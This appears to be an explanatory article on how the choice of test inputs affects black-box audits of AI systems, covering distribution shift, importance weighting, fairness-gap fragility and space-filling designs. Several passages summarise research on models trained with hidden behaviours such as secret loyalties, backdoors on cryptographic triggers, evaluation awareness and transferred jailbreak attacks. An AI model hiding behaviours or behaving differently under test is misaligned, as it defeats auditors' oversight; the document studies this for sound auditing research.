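# How the choice of test inputs shapes what black-box audits of AI systems reveal

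## What a black-box audit can ask and what it must choose

An audit of an AI system is a structured test of whether the system meets some requirement, such as treating men and women alike or refusing to help make weapons. Auditors differ in how much of the system they can see. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. They cannot see the code, the training data or the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine its behaviour). Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three other kinds of access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, for instance the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access lets auditors inspect the whole model and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as documentation, training data and the developer's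 own test results.

Each input that an auditor sends is a probe. For a bank's lending model, a probe is a loan application with income, savings, job and credit history filled in, and the output is an estimate of risk. For a chat assistant, a probe is a message or a whole conversation, and the output is a reply. An auditor cannot try every possible probe. A form with twenty fields and five options in each allows about 95 trillion applications, and the number of possible messages has no natural limit. The auditor has to choose perhaps a few thousand probes, and sees the system's behaviour only on those.

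The rule behind that choice is the probe distribution, Q, which makes some probes more likely than others. Sometimes the auditor states Q, as when an examiner draws 2,000 applications at random from last year's files, but often nobody does. Testers who type whatever comes to mind also have a Q, though nobody could write it down. The deployment distribution, P, is how often each kind of input turns up when the system is in real use. P and Q can differ without anyone intending it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, and whose owner then drives only in a snowy region. P for that owner is also very different from P for all owners together, so an auditor who refers to "real use" has to specify which users they mean.

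### Four questions, four kinds of probe

Whether Q is a good choice depends on the target quantity, the number or fact that the audit is meant to establish. An auditor may want to know how often something happens in real use, such as what share of the assistant's replies contain dangerous advice, or how much the lending model's approval rates differ between men and women. The answer is an average over P, so the probes must come from P or from a distribution whose relation to P the auditor knows. Or the auditor may want to know whether something can happen at all, such as whether any message gets the assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent. Frequency then doesn't matter, and the best probes are those most likely to make the system fail, however odd they look, because a single failure proves that it can happen.

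An auditor who wants to know which features drive a decision (would this applicant have got the loan under another name?) needs matched probes that differ only in the feature at issue, because applicants picked at random differ in many features at once. The remaining question is whether two systems are the same, such as the model behind the bank's interface today and the one a regulator approved last year. Only probes that the two would score differently can tell them apart, so a typical application, which most lending models would score alike, is nearly useless.

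Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write several such requirements in one notation, which makes it easy to see where P appears. Let f be the system and x an input.

- Worst case: the maximum of loss(f(x), x) over all x in a set S must not exceed a limit η. The loss might be how toxic a reply is.
- Group fairness: the difference between the average of f(x) in group 1 and the average of f(x) in group 2 must not exceed η, with x drawn from a stated distribution.
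- Individual fairness: for every pair x and x′, the difference between f(x) and f(x′) must not exceed L times the distance between x and x′, so that similar people get similar treatment.

Only the group requirement contains a distribution of inputs, so the gap can change when the pool of applicants changes, even if the model stays the same. The worst-case requirement uses a set S instead, and someone has to decide which inputs S includes. The individual requirement needs a measure of how similar two applicants are, and choosing that measure means deciding which pairs to compare.

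*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists "distributional validity", meaning that the test inputs represent the deployment distribution, among the minimum conditions for inferring behaviour in use from behaviour in a test. This condition is necessary for estimating a failure rate but not for finding a single real failure, since a reply with working instructions for a weapon is a failure even if no ordinary user would have written the prompt.

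### One assistant, three failure rates

Suppose that a chat assistant gets three kinds of request, and that its failure rate differs sharply among them.

| Kind of request | Share of real use | Failure rate | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.01% | 99 |
| Sensitive | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| High-risk | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |

In real use the assistant fails about 399 times in a million, or 0.04%. An auditor who sends equal numbers of each kind of request will find a failure rate of (0.01% + 1% + 20%) / 3, or 7.0%. An auditor who sends only high-risk requests will find 20%. The assistant and the access are the same in each case and nobody has made a mistake, so the rates differ only because the mix of requests does.

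Someone who wants to know how often users run into a failure needs the 0.04% figure. Someone worried about the people who make high-risk requests needs the 20% figure, because the millions of harmless exchanges about recipes and spreadsheets are irrelevant to that concern. The 7.0% figure describes a population of users that does not exist, but it can still serve as a score for comparing two versions of the assistant if the auditor wants each kind of request to count equally. As a failure rate in real use, it would be too high by a factor of about 175.

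Equal testing also yields a separate failure rate for each kind of request. An auditor who knows the shares in real use can then recover the real-use failure rate of 0.04% by multiplying each result by its importance weight, P divided by Q: about 2.97 for ordinary requests, 0.03 for sensitive ones and 0.003 for high-risk ones. An auditor who tested only high-risk requests cannot do this, because there are no results for the other kinds to weight. That auditor would also have missed half of all the failures that users meet. Ordinary requests almost never fail, but they are so common that they account for a quarter of all failures.

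### The dispute over access

Much of the debate about black-box audits has been about how much access auditors should have, rather than which inputs they should test. As far as was publicly known when Casper and colleagues wrote, external audits of the leading proprietary systems had mostly relied on inputs and outputs. Some in the industry preferred this approach. When lobbying on the draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues counter that black-box tests miss unusual failures, give unreliable explanations of decisions and offer little help in fixing the problems they find. They also point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

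Cen and Alur ask what access an auditor needs at a minimum. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so only the finished model shows how the deployed system acts. Black-box access is the weakest form of access to the finished model, but it exposes few trade secrets, works unchanged when the developer changes the architecture, and lets the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen. Cen and Alur conclude that it is a workable minimum. Casper and colleagues argue against treating black-box access as sufficient, but Cen and Alur do not claim that it always is, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both also hold that fuller access can tell an auditor more about how to correct a fault.

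What an audit needs in practice depends on the question. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools that compares selection rates or scores across sex and race. Cen and Alur doubt that this calls for anything stronger than black-box access, because the law concerns outcomes and the quantities are simple rates. The audit does need a distribution of applicants, Q. The city's rules prescribe records of the tool's actual use and allow made-up test data where there are too few records. They give no guidance on how to make up the data, which leaves Q unspecified in those cases, and different choices can lead to very different verdicts.

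Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, have since measured part of the trade-off. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the audited model and the number of queries they got. When the auditors estimated the gap between two groups in a classifier's average predictions, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditing networks. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, since the gap is a property of the outputs. Access mattered more when the auditors had to detect whether a developer had swapped in the model's answer to a different input. With only yes-or-no predictions, detection stayed at chance however many queries the auditors had, and it improved only with access to the scores and layers behind the prediction. Goyal and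 colleagues drew the queries in both tasks at random from a fixed distribution, so their results don't show what better-chosen queries would have achieved.

### Which limits belong to the access and which to the probes

Some of the problems Casper and colleagues list would remain whatever inputs an auditor chose. An auditor with only black-box access cannot test a safety filter separately from the model behind it, trace a fault to the data that caused it, or retrain the model to check for dormant dangerous abilities. Cen and Alur add that such an auditor cannot determine the developer's intentions, which often matter in law. Srivastava proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can misbehave on a secret trigger that no tester with realistic computing power could find without the key.

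Other complaints are about the test inputs. Casper and colleagues write that black-box evaluations are "biased by how evaluators design inputs", and an experiment on lending shows how large that bias can be. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, had language models rate 1,000 applicants from a German credit dataset as good or bad risks. When only the stated gender changed, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, put the chance of bad credit only 0.69 percentage points lower for women than for men. When the researchers left gender out and inserted first names used almost exclusively by one sex, the gap rose to 4.26 points. When they included any name with at least 60% of its bearers of one sex, it fell to 0.54. A model adapted to finance rated women as worse risks than men when the form stated their gender, but as better risks when only a name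 suggested it.

Cyberey and colleagues count this against black-box testing, because nobody can list every word that hints at gender. Their white-box method, which shifts the model's internal representation of gender, gave 5.11 for the Llama model. That result gave a reason to look further, but the 4.26 came from a black-box test. Across the four models, inserting names also changed how much other variables, such as employment and savings, affected the result, and did so more than stating the gender did. Some of the larger gap may therefore have little to do with gender.

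The choice of prompts also matters when auditing chat models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and set an AI agent to identify it. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Extra techniques, such as writing the first words of the model's reply for it, brought no gain on their own. When a helper model supplied a wide variety of prompts to use with these techniques, success rose to between 52% and 58%, higher than with any tool that examined the model's internals. The gains were largest on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On those models, the best of these prompting tools succeeded in more than 80% of runs, even after the tougher of two kinds of training against disclosure. The gains were modest on models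 that had learned from example conversations, and mostly disappeared after the tougher training. Some of the techniques need more access than a chat window provides, but most of the improvement came from the prompts.

In the same experiments, which set of probes worked better depended on the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent summaries from Petri, an automated tester they ran on its standard scenarios, largely about opportunities for sabotage. With these summaries, the agent did slightly worse overall than with chat alone. It caught excessive deference to users more often, in 41 of 64 runs rather than 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare less often, in 37 rather than 60.

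Many limits of black-box audits stem from both restricted access and the choice of probes, because access to a model's internals often helps auditors find probes. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models, which researchers then sent to the closed models as plain text. Black-box access was enough to trigger the failures, but finding the text required access to the internals of other models. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that an input is a test, is another mixed case. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, cites it as a reason for white-box access, but it arises partly because probes do not look like real use.

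Some AI developers now give outside evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Such access removes some of the limits above, but evaluators must still choose the model's inputs. Cyberey and colleagues' white-box method, for example, needs sample texts to learn how a model represents race or gender internally. For one legal model, their measure of racial bias in convictions was 19.66 with one set of texts and 4.62 with another.

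## Errors that arise when test inputs differ from real use

An audit can score each input x with a result r(x), for example 1 if an assistant's reply contains dangerous advice and 0 if it doesn't. An auditor who draws test inputs from a distribution Q estimates the average of r(x) over Q, even if they wanted the average over a different distribution.

- The average in the test tends towards the sum of Q(x) · r(x) over all inputs.
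- The average in real use is the sum of P(x) · r(x) over all inputs.

The failure rate measured in a finite test differs by chance from the expected rate for the distribution the test inputs come from, but more probes shrink that error. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 2,000 probes and 0.07 with 200,000. Sending more probes from the same distribution does not reduce the difference between its expected failure rate and the rate in real use, and the margin of error does not include that difference.

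### How far apart the two averages can be

Total variation distance measures how much P and Q differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It ranges from 0, when P and Q are identical, to 1, when they have no inputs in common. If 30% of a bank's real applicants are self-employed but only 10% of the test applicants are, the distance is at least 0.2. *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025), a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, proves that the distance also equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs.

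For any outcome between 0 and 1, the two averages differ by at most this distance. Their difference is the sum of (P(x) − Q(x)) · r(x) over all inputs. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the total by which P exceeds Q on some inputs equals the total by which it falls short on the rest, and that total is the distance. Multiplying by r(x), which is between 0 and 1, cannot increase either total. The error therefore reaches its limit only in extreme cases, such as when the system fails on every input that the test under-represents and on no others.

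About 98.9% of real requests to the chat assistant are ordinary. If an auditor sends equal numbers of all three kinds of request, the distance between the test inputs and real use is 0.989 − 0.333, or about 0.66. The actual error in the failure rate was only 0.07, because even the over-represented requests usually succeed.

The limit is less reassuring for rare failures. If a test gives a failure rate of 0.04% and the distance is only 0.01, the true rate could still be as high as 1.04%, or 26 times the measured rate.

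An auditor of a chat system also cannot directly calculate the distance between test inputs and real use, because almost no message appears word for word in both samples, even when the samples are large. The auditor can sort messages into kinds and compare the shares, but this gives only a lower limit on the distance, because the shares can match exactly even when the messages within each kind differ in language, length or tone.

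### Inputs that the test almost never draws

A set of inputs, A, might make up 10% of real use but only 1 in 100,000 draws from the test distribution Q. If one system never fails and another fails on every input in A and nowhere else, their failure rates in real use are 0% and 10%. An auditor who sends 2,000 probes drawn from Q has a 98% chance of drawing nothing from A, and in that case both systems show no failures. No statistical method can distinguish the systems from these results, so any single estimate of the failure rate is off by at least 5 percentage points for one of them.

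The total variation bound still holds here, since the distance is at least 0.0999. But it helps only an auditor who knows how common A is in real use, and someone whose test includes no inputs from A may not know that A exists. If A is nearly all of real use, as snow is for the car owner in Srivastava's example, the bound allows almost any failure rate. To say more, the auditor has to assume something about the system that the test provides no evidence for, such as that a lending model treats self-employed applicants like employees with the same income.

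### Correcting the average with importance weights

When Q reaches every kind of input, importance weights can correct the average. Each input x appears in the test with probability Q(x) and is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), so on average it contributes P(x) · r(x), as in real use. Owen (2018) states in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that this requires Q(x) to be above zero wherever P(x) · r(x) is not zero. Auditors often know P only up to a constant factor, in which case they divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of probes. Q must then cover every input that occurs in real use, including those on which the system never fails.

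The auditor also needs to know P, and a small error in it can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose the auditor assumes that high-risk requests to the assistant are 0.1% of use, but they are actually 0.3%, with the share of ordinary requests lower by the same amount. The true failure rate is then about 799 in a million, twice the 399 that the auditor would calculate, even though the assumed and true distributions differ by only 0.002 in total variation distance. Developers can estimate such shares from usage logs, but an outside auditor usually has to guess them or ask the developer.

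Even with the right weights, reweighting costs precision. The usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size, which estimates how many direct draws from P would give an equally precise answer:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of probes. If a few weights are very large, the result depends almost entirely on the probes that carry them. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, compares this to an election in which a few people's votes count as thousands and most people's as fractions. Suppose an auditor sends the assistant 3,000 probes, of which only 30 are ordinary requests. Each of those 30 gets a weight of 98.9, and the effective sample size is about 31. A single failure among them would raise the estimated failure rate by 3.3 percentage points, which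 is more than 80 times the true rate.

In one example, Owen estimates the chance that a software project with ten steps takes more than 70 days, which occurred in only 2 of 10,000 ordinary simulations. To see more overruns, Owen made every step take four times as long on average and then reweighted the results to correct for the change. The 10,000 simulations had an effective sample size of about 4.9, and one of them carried 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four steps that usually determine the finishing date worked much better.

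The formula is only a rough guide, however, because it ignores the outcome the auditor wants to measure, as Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. If the auditor sends the assistant 1,000 requests of each kind, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 1,020. That is about right for a trait equally common in all three kinds of request, such as long replies. But the same 3,000 probes estimate the failure rate as precisely as about 4,030 draws from real use would, because half of all failures come from high-risk requests, which the test covers heavily. The formula could not produce that figure, because its result never exceeds the number of probes.

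A more serious problem for auditors is that the formula for effective sample size uses only the weights of the inputs they drew. Suppose a set of test applications matches real use perfectly except that it contains no self-employed people. The weights are then all equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum, yet the test gives no information about the self-employed. A high effective sample size therefore does not show that the test distribution Q covers the real-use distribution P, although a low one is often a warning.

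One safeguard is to draw some of the probes from P, the distribution of real inputs. Owen shows that if a tenth of them come from P, no weight can exceed 10, however badly the auditor chose the rest. This requires a sample of real inputs, which an outside auditor may not have.

Reweighting individual messages is also harder than reweighting broad categories. Owen cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of draws needed for a generic outcome is roughly e raised to the power of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average logarithm of the weight in real use. A divergence of 5 requires about 150 draws, and a divergence of 20 requires about 485 million. Long test messages can differ from real ones in many small ways, and these differences add up in the logarithm. Weighting by category avoids this problem only if the test messages within each category resemble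 the real ones. The weights are also valid only if the auditor fixed Q in advance, so probes chosen based on earlier answers need a different correction.

### Why gaps between groups are more fragile

Many audits measure demographic parity, the difference between the rates at which two groups get a favourable decision. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) prove in *P2NIA* that testing on the wrong distribution can distort this gap by as much as the total variation distance between the test distribution and the one in real use. The same holds for equality of opportunity and equalized odds, which compare the groups' rates among people with the same true outcome.

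The proof constructs a case that can be pictured as a lending model. Each application contains the applicant's group, a marker that is on or off, and a random number between 0 and 1. When the marker is off, the model approves everyone whose number is above one half, whatever their group. When it is on, the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. In real use the marker is never on, so the gap in approval rates between the groups is zero. In the auditor's data it is on for a fraction α of applicants, and the gap is α. With α = 0.1, the auditor finds approval rates of 55% and 45% for a model that treats the bank's actual applicants equally. If the marker were instead on for some applicants in real use but never in the auditor's data, the auditor would find no gap in a model that has one.

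The theorem shows that an error of α can occur, but it does not show that such errors are typical or set an upper limit. The error can be much larger than α when one of the groups is small. Suppose a group makes up 50 of every 1,000 applicants, both in the test and in real use. A total variation distance of 0.02 means that 20 of the 1,000 may be different people, and all 20 may be in that group. If the model rejects the original 20 and approves their replacements, the overall approval rate rises by only 2 percentage points, but the group's rate rises by 20/50, or 40 points.

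In general, a distance of d can move a group's rate by up to d divided by the group's share of inputs, here 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. If both groups' shares stay fixed, the gap can move by up to d divided by the smaller share. Even with two equal groups, this is 2d, twice the error in the theorem's example. Measures that split the groups further can move even more. If a fifth of the small group would repay a loan, the approval rate among its creditworthy members depends on only 1% of all inputs, so with a distance of 0.02 that rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

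Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, write several fairness measures in one form that makes the division by each group's share explicit. They trained one classifier per dataset, then repeatedly drew 1,000 records and recomputed the fairness gap. The results varied widely, even though neither the model nor the population had changed. They propose reporting the largest gap over every distribution within a chosen distance of the data. They use Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far people's features would have to change as well as how many people would differ. Their method treats group membership and true outcomes as reliable and fixed, and someone still has to decide how large a distance is plausible.

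A group's approval rate also affects how much its result can change when the inputs change. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives limits for cases in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. For demographic parity, groups with approval rates near 50% are potentially the most sensitive to such changes.

Some large differences between P and Q do no harm, though. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) defines a shift in which the groups' shares change but the people within each group stay typical of it. The paper studies this shift in training data, where it can make a model less accurate for one group. In test data, the same kind of shift leaves each group's approval rate unchanged. An auditor can therefore raise a small group from 5% of the probes to 50%, a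 distance of 0.45 between P and Q, and still measure the gap in approval rates correctly, while estimating the small group's rate more precisely. The extra members must be typical of the group, which makes them harder to find than just any members.

### A California model tested on other states

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the effect on Folktables, a dataset built from US census data. They trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and measured the gap between men and women. The true gap for Californians was 0.01. They then considered an auditor who had no Californian data and used another state's instead. On average, the auditor's estimate was wrong by about 0.13. Nearly all of the error was overestimation, because the measure ignores which sex is ahead and cannot go below zero.

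The auditor would have called the model unfair if it had used data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set the largest acceptable difference in selection rates at 0.2, based on the 80% rule, a rule of thumb under which one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. Because that rule limits a ratio, a maximum difference of 0.2 only roughly matches it. For example, selection rates of 30% and 20% differ by only 0.1 but fail the 80% rule. Applying the 80% rule directly might have changed the list of states.

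The estimate from Wyoming's data describes reasonably well how the model would treat people in Wyoming, but not how it treats Californians. An auditor who did not know where the platform's users lived could not tell which state's estimate they needed. The experiment also shows that realistic test data are not enough to prevent this error, since all the records came from real people in the same country and had the same fields.

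### Letting the platform supply the data

As a remedy, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the platform provide data that reflect its own users. Their scheme, P2NIA, has six steps:

1. The auditor tells the platform which protected group to examine and how many records to provide.
2. The platform runs its model on part of its internal data and records each person's features, true outcome and prediction.
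3. The platform chooses how to protect privacy, either by adding noise to the records or by training a generator of synthetic ones.
4. It produces the requested number of protected records.
5. It releases them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the fairness measure from them.

The auditor never queries the model. The privacy protection is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any given release. With the noise method, the platform randomly changes some entries at a known rate, so the auditor can correct for the changes on average. The synthetic methods are designed to preserve the relations between group, true outcome and prediction, because the fairness measures depend on them.

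In tests on Folktables and an older census dataset, demographic parity estimates from the released records came close to the true gap even with modest samples, while estimates from black-box queries converged on a wrong value. The comparison favours the scheme because the black-box auditor knew only which values each field could take and drew every field independently and uniformly, which produces many implausible people. An auditor with census records could do better, though the Californian example shows that they could still go badly wrong. The main results also used a weak privacy guarantee, ε = 10, under which one person's data can change the probability of a release by a factor of about 22,000. Stronger privacy made the estimates less accurate.

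P2NIA removes the auditor's uncertainty about P only if the platform is honest. The platform selects the records, labels them and applies the privacy method, so it could leave out customers whom the model treats badly or label the records with a fairer model. An auditor who could also query the live system might check some of the labels, but the privacy noise would make the comparison less precise, and the check would not reveal missing customers. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) instead disregard everything the platform says about its system, because an auditor cannot verify it independently. They rely only on the answers to the auditors' own queries, so the auditors must find representative inputs themselves.

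### Pooling the probes of several auditors

Biswas and colleagues suggest that auditors with different data, such as hospitals or employers, combine their results. Each auditor queries the model with its own records and shares only the number of queries and the number of positive decisions for each of the two groups. Adding up these counts before calculating the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions gives the same answer as pooling all the queries, without revealing any of them.

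When test inputs are divided unevenly among auditors, having each auditor send the same number of queries can distort their pooled estimate. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, judged whether online comments were toxic. It flagged 20.8% of comments mentioning Christians and 43.6% of those mentioning Muslims, a gap of 22.8 percentage points. The researchers divided the comments unevenly among 20 honest auditors, each of whom sent 300 queries per round. When auditors drew from their full sets every time, so that they could repeat queries, the pooled estimate of the gap was 15.1 points after the first round and 15.7 points at the end, still nearly a third too small.

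The error arises because Q and P differ. Each auditor contributed a twentieth of the queries, so a small collection of comments counted as much as a large one. The error was at most 0.001 when the collections were nearly alike, but it reached 0.117 for the comments about Christians and Muslims when the collections were very uneven. In a comparison of comments about Black and White people, the true gap of −0.060 was just outside the tolerance of 0.05, but the pooled estimate fell within it, so honest auditors would have passed a model that should have failed.

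Biswas and colleagues solve this by not letting auditors repeat queries. Auditors with small collections then run out of comments while those with large ones continue, and once the model has processed every comment, the estimate equals the true gap. Weighting each auditor's counts by the size of its collection would also remove the bias. Both solutions depend on the collections together forming the population the model serves, which Biswas and colleagues state as an assumption. If no participating auditor holds records from some part of that population, more queries and better weights cannot make up for the missing records.

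Pooling also requires the auditors to trust one another, because they cannot see each other's queries. In a simpler version of the scheme, where each auditor reports once, two dishonest auditors out of 22 could bring the −0.228 gap within the tolerance by inventing counts. Their reports looked plausible because honest auditors with unusual collections can report equally lopsided numbers.

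## Spreading test inputs evenly with Latin hypercubes and related designs

An auditor who lacks records of real use cannot draw probes from P, but can spread them over the whole range of possible inputs, regardless of how common each one is. Statisticians call such a set of probes a space-filling design. They developed the idea for computer simulators, which pose much the same problem as a black-box audit. A simulator of a burning gas or a leaking reactor computes a result from a few input values. Its equations are too complicated to predict the result from, and a single run can take hours, so researchers have to learn how the simulator behaves from a small number of runs.

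Koehler and Owen (1996) explain in *Computer Experiments* why a regular grid of test inputs wastes runs. With four inputs and five values of each, a grid takes 625 runs but tests only five values of any one input. If the output depends mainly on one input, the 625 runs yield little more than five different outputs. Changing one input at a time takes fewer runs, but it misses effects that appear only when two inputs change together.

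Most simulators always return the same output for the same input, so repeating a run normally adds no information. Santner, Williams and Notz (2014) note an exception in *The Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*. When a third party runs the code, repeating an earlier input can reveal whether someone has changed the code. An auditor who tests a bank's lending model over several weeks can likewise repeat earlier inputs to check whether the model has changed.

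### Five applicants and two inputs

A Latin hypercube is a design that covers the range of every input evenly with as few runs as the researcher can afford. To choose five test applicants for a lending model by income and savings, an auditor would take these steps:

1. Divide the range of each input into five equal bands. If incomes run from $0 to $100,000 and savings from $0 to $50,000, the bands are $20,000 and $10,000 wide.
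2. Put the numbers 1 to 5 in random order for income, then do the same separately for savings.
3. Pair the first number in one list with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on.
4. Choose a value within each band, either at random or in the middle.

One possible result, using a pairing from Santner and colleagues and the middle of each band, is:

| Applicant | Income band | Savings band | Income | Savings |
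|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | $70,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | $90,000 | $35,000 |

Every income band and every savings band appears exactly once. A third input, such as age, would need another shuffled list but no more applicants. However, the five applicants leave 20 of the 25 combinations of income and savings bands empty. A worse problem arises in 1 of every 60 possible shuffles, when all the pairs fall on a diagonal, so that savings either rise or fall steadily as income rises. The auditor then cannot tell which of the two inputs affected the model's answers.

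Santner and colleagues compared the design in the table with a diagonal one. They used each to predict a simple function of two inputs at 100 other points, and the diagonal design did better only near the diagonal. *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, a 2025 review, warns that randomly generated Latin hypercubes often fill the space poorly and notes that "space-filling" has no single rigorous definition.

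### Comparison with random and stratified sampling

*A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 1979) introduced Latin hypercube sampling and compared it with two older methods. In random sampling, the researcher draws each input combination independently. Five applicants drawn this way cover all five equally likely income bands only 3.8% of the time. In stratified sampling, the researcher divides the whole space into cells and draws from every cell. This guarantees coverage of combinations, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting each of 20 inputs in two gives more than a million cells.

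McKay and colleagues tested the methods on a reactor-safety program that calculated the pressure in a water-filled pipe during the 20 milliseconds after it burst. Four inputs were uncertain: the rate at which the water changed phase, a drag coefficient, the number of bubbles and the roughness of the pipe. Each method used 16 runs. For stratified sampling, they split each input at its median and took one run from each of the 16 resulting cells. For the Latin hypercube, they split each input into 16 bands. They repeated the comparison 50 times to see how much the estimates varied.

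All three methods gave about the same average pressure over the 50 repetitions, as expected, because McKay and colleagues had proved that all three estimates are unbiased. But the standard deviation of the Latin hypercube estimate was about a quarter of that for random sampling. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so random sampling would have needed about 256 runs to match the precision of 16 Latin hypercube runs. Stratified sampling also improved on random sampling, but by much less.

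McKay and colleagues also proved that the variance under Latin hypercube sampling is never larger than under random sampling if the output is monotonic in each input, that is, if raising one input always moves the output in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. A lending model may satisfy this for income but not for age, if it rates both the youngest and the oldest applicants as worse risks. Santner and colleagues point out that few researchers know enough about a simulator to assume monotonicity. Those who do can find the highest and lowest outputs at the edges of the input ranges, so they should test there instead of spreading runs evenly if they are looking for the worst case.

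Without monotonicity, a Latin hypercube can do worse than random sampling. Suppose a fraud filter flags every applicant who is above the median in income or savings and below it in the other, and that this describes half of all applicants. A Latin hypercube of two applicants contains either two who are flagged or two who aren't, so the estimated share of flagged applicants is always 0% or 100%, although the true share is 50%. Two random applicants would give 50% half the time, and the variance of the estimate would be half as large.

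### Which part of the error goes away

Stein (1987), in *Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling*, showed that the gain depends on how far the output is additive, that is, a sum of separate contributions from each input. Koehler and Owen set out the result by splitting the variance of the output into two parts. Let A be the part due to inputs acting separately, and B the part due to inputs acting in combination. With n runs, the variance of the estimated average is:

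- (A + B) / n under random sampling
- about B / n under Latin hypercube sampling, when n is large

If income and savings each lower an applicant's estimated risk by an amount that does not depend on the other, B is zero and nearly all the random error disappears. If 90% of the variance is additive, 1,000 Latin hypercube probes are about as precise as 10,000 random ones. For the fraud filter, A is zero because neither income nor savings has any effect on its own, so even a large Latin hypercube is no more precise than the same number of random probes. In the reactor program, a quarter of the standard deviation means a sixteenth of the variance. By Stein's formula, about 94% of the variance would then be additive, but the formula describes large samples and 16 runs is a small one.

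A Latin hypercube can therefore greatly improve an audit's estimate of an average score. It helps much less when the audit concerns people with an unusual combination of characteristics, because errors specific to such combinations belong to B.

### Keeping points apart to predict the output everywhere

When an audit aims to predict what the system would do with any input, including untested ones, a good design leaves no large region of the input space unexplored. Koehler and Owen use petrol stations to illustrate two ways of measuring this. A minimax design places the stations to minimize the longest journey any customer must make to the nearest one. A maximin design places them so that the two closest stations are as far apart as possible, which suits owners who want to avoid competition. With few points, maximin designs tend to put them at the edges of the space and minimax designs in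 its interior.

Researchers often combine the second idea with a Latin hypercube by choosing the shuffle whose two closest points are farthest apart. If both input ranges in the five-applicant example run from 0 to 1, the two closest applicants are 0.45 apart in the table but only 0.28 apart in the diagonal design, so the diagonal design would not be chosen.

Another approach is to choose the points that should make predictions most accurate on average. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) treats the simulator's unknown output as a random function. In the usual version, a Gaussian process, outputs at nearby inputs are strongly correlated, and the correlation fades with distance. The prediction matches every observed result exactly, and its uncertainty grows away from the tested points. If researchers fix the correlations in advance, that uncertainty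 depends on where the points are but not on the results there, so they can compare designs before running the simulator.

Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989), in *Designs for Computer Experiments*, applied this to a simulation of the breakdown of propane with two uncertain inputs. They chose nine points to minimise the expected squared error averaged over the whole square of possible inputs. Earlier researchers had used a 3 × 3 grid and fitted a quadratic. Sacks, Schiller and Welch checked both predictions against the simulator at 10,201 points. The average squared error was 16.3 for the older method and between 1.6 and 2.2 for theirs, depending on which of four mirror images of the design they used. They had changed the prediction method as well as the points, so the choice of points accounts for only part of the improvement.

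The best points also depend on how smoothly the researcher assumes the output varies. In the propane study, θ set how quickly the correlation faded, with larger values allowing sharper changes. A design and predictor based on θ = 100 were only 11% as efficient as the best possible when the true value was 0.25. Sacks, Schiller and Welch chose θ = 1, which gave at least 80% of the best efficiency for every true value they tried between 0.25 and 100. Their outputs came from differential equations and varied smoothly. The output of a lending model that rejects everyone below an income threshold changes abruptly at that threshold, so a prediction based on test applicants on either side gives little information about exactly where it lies.

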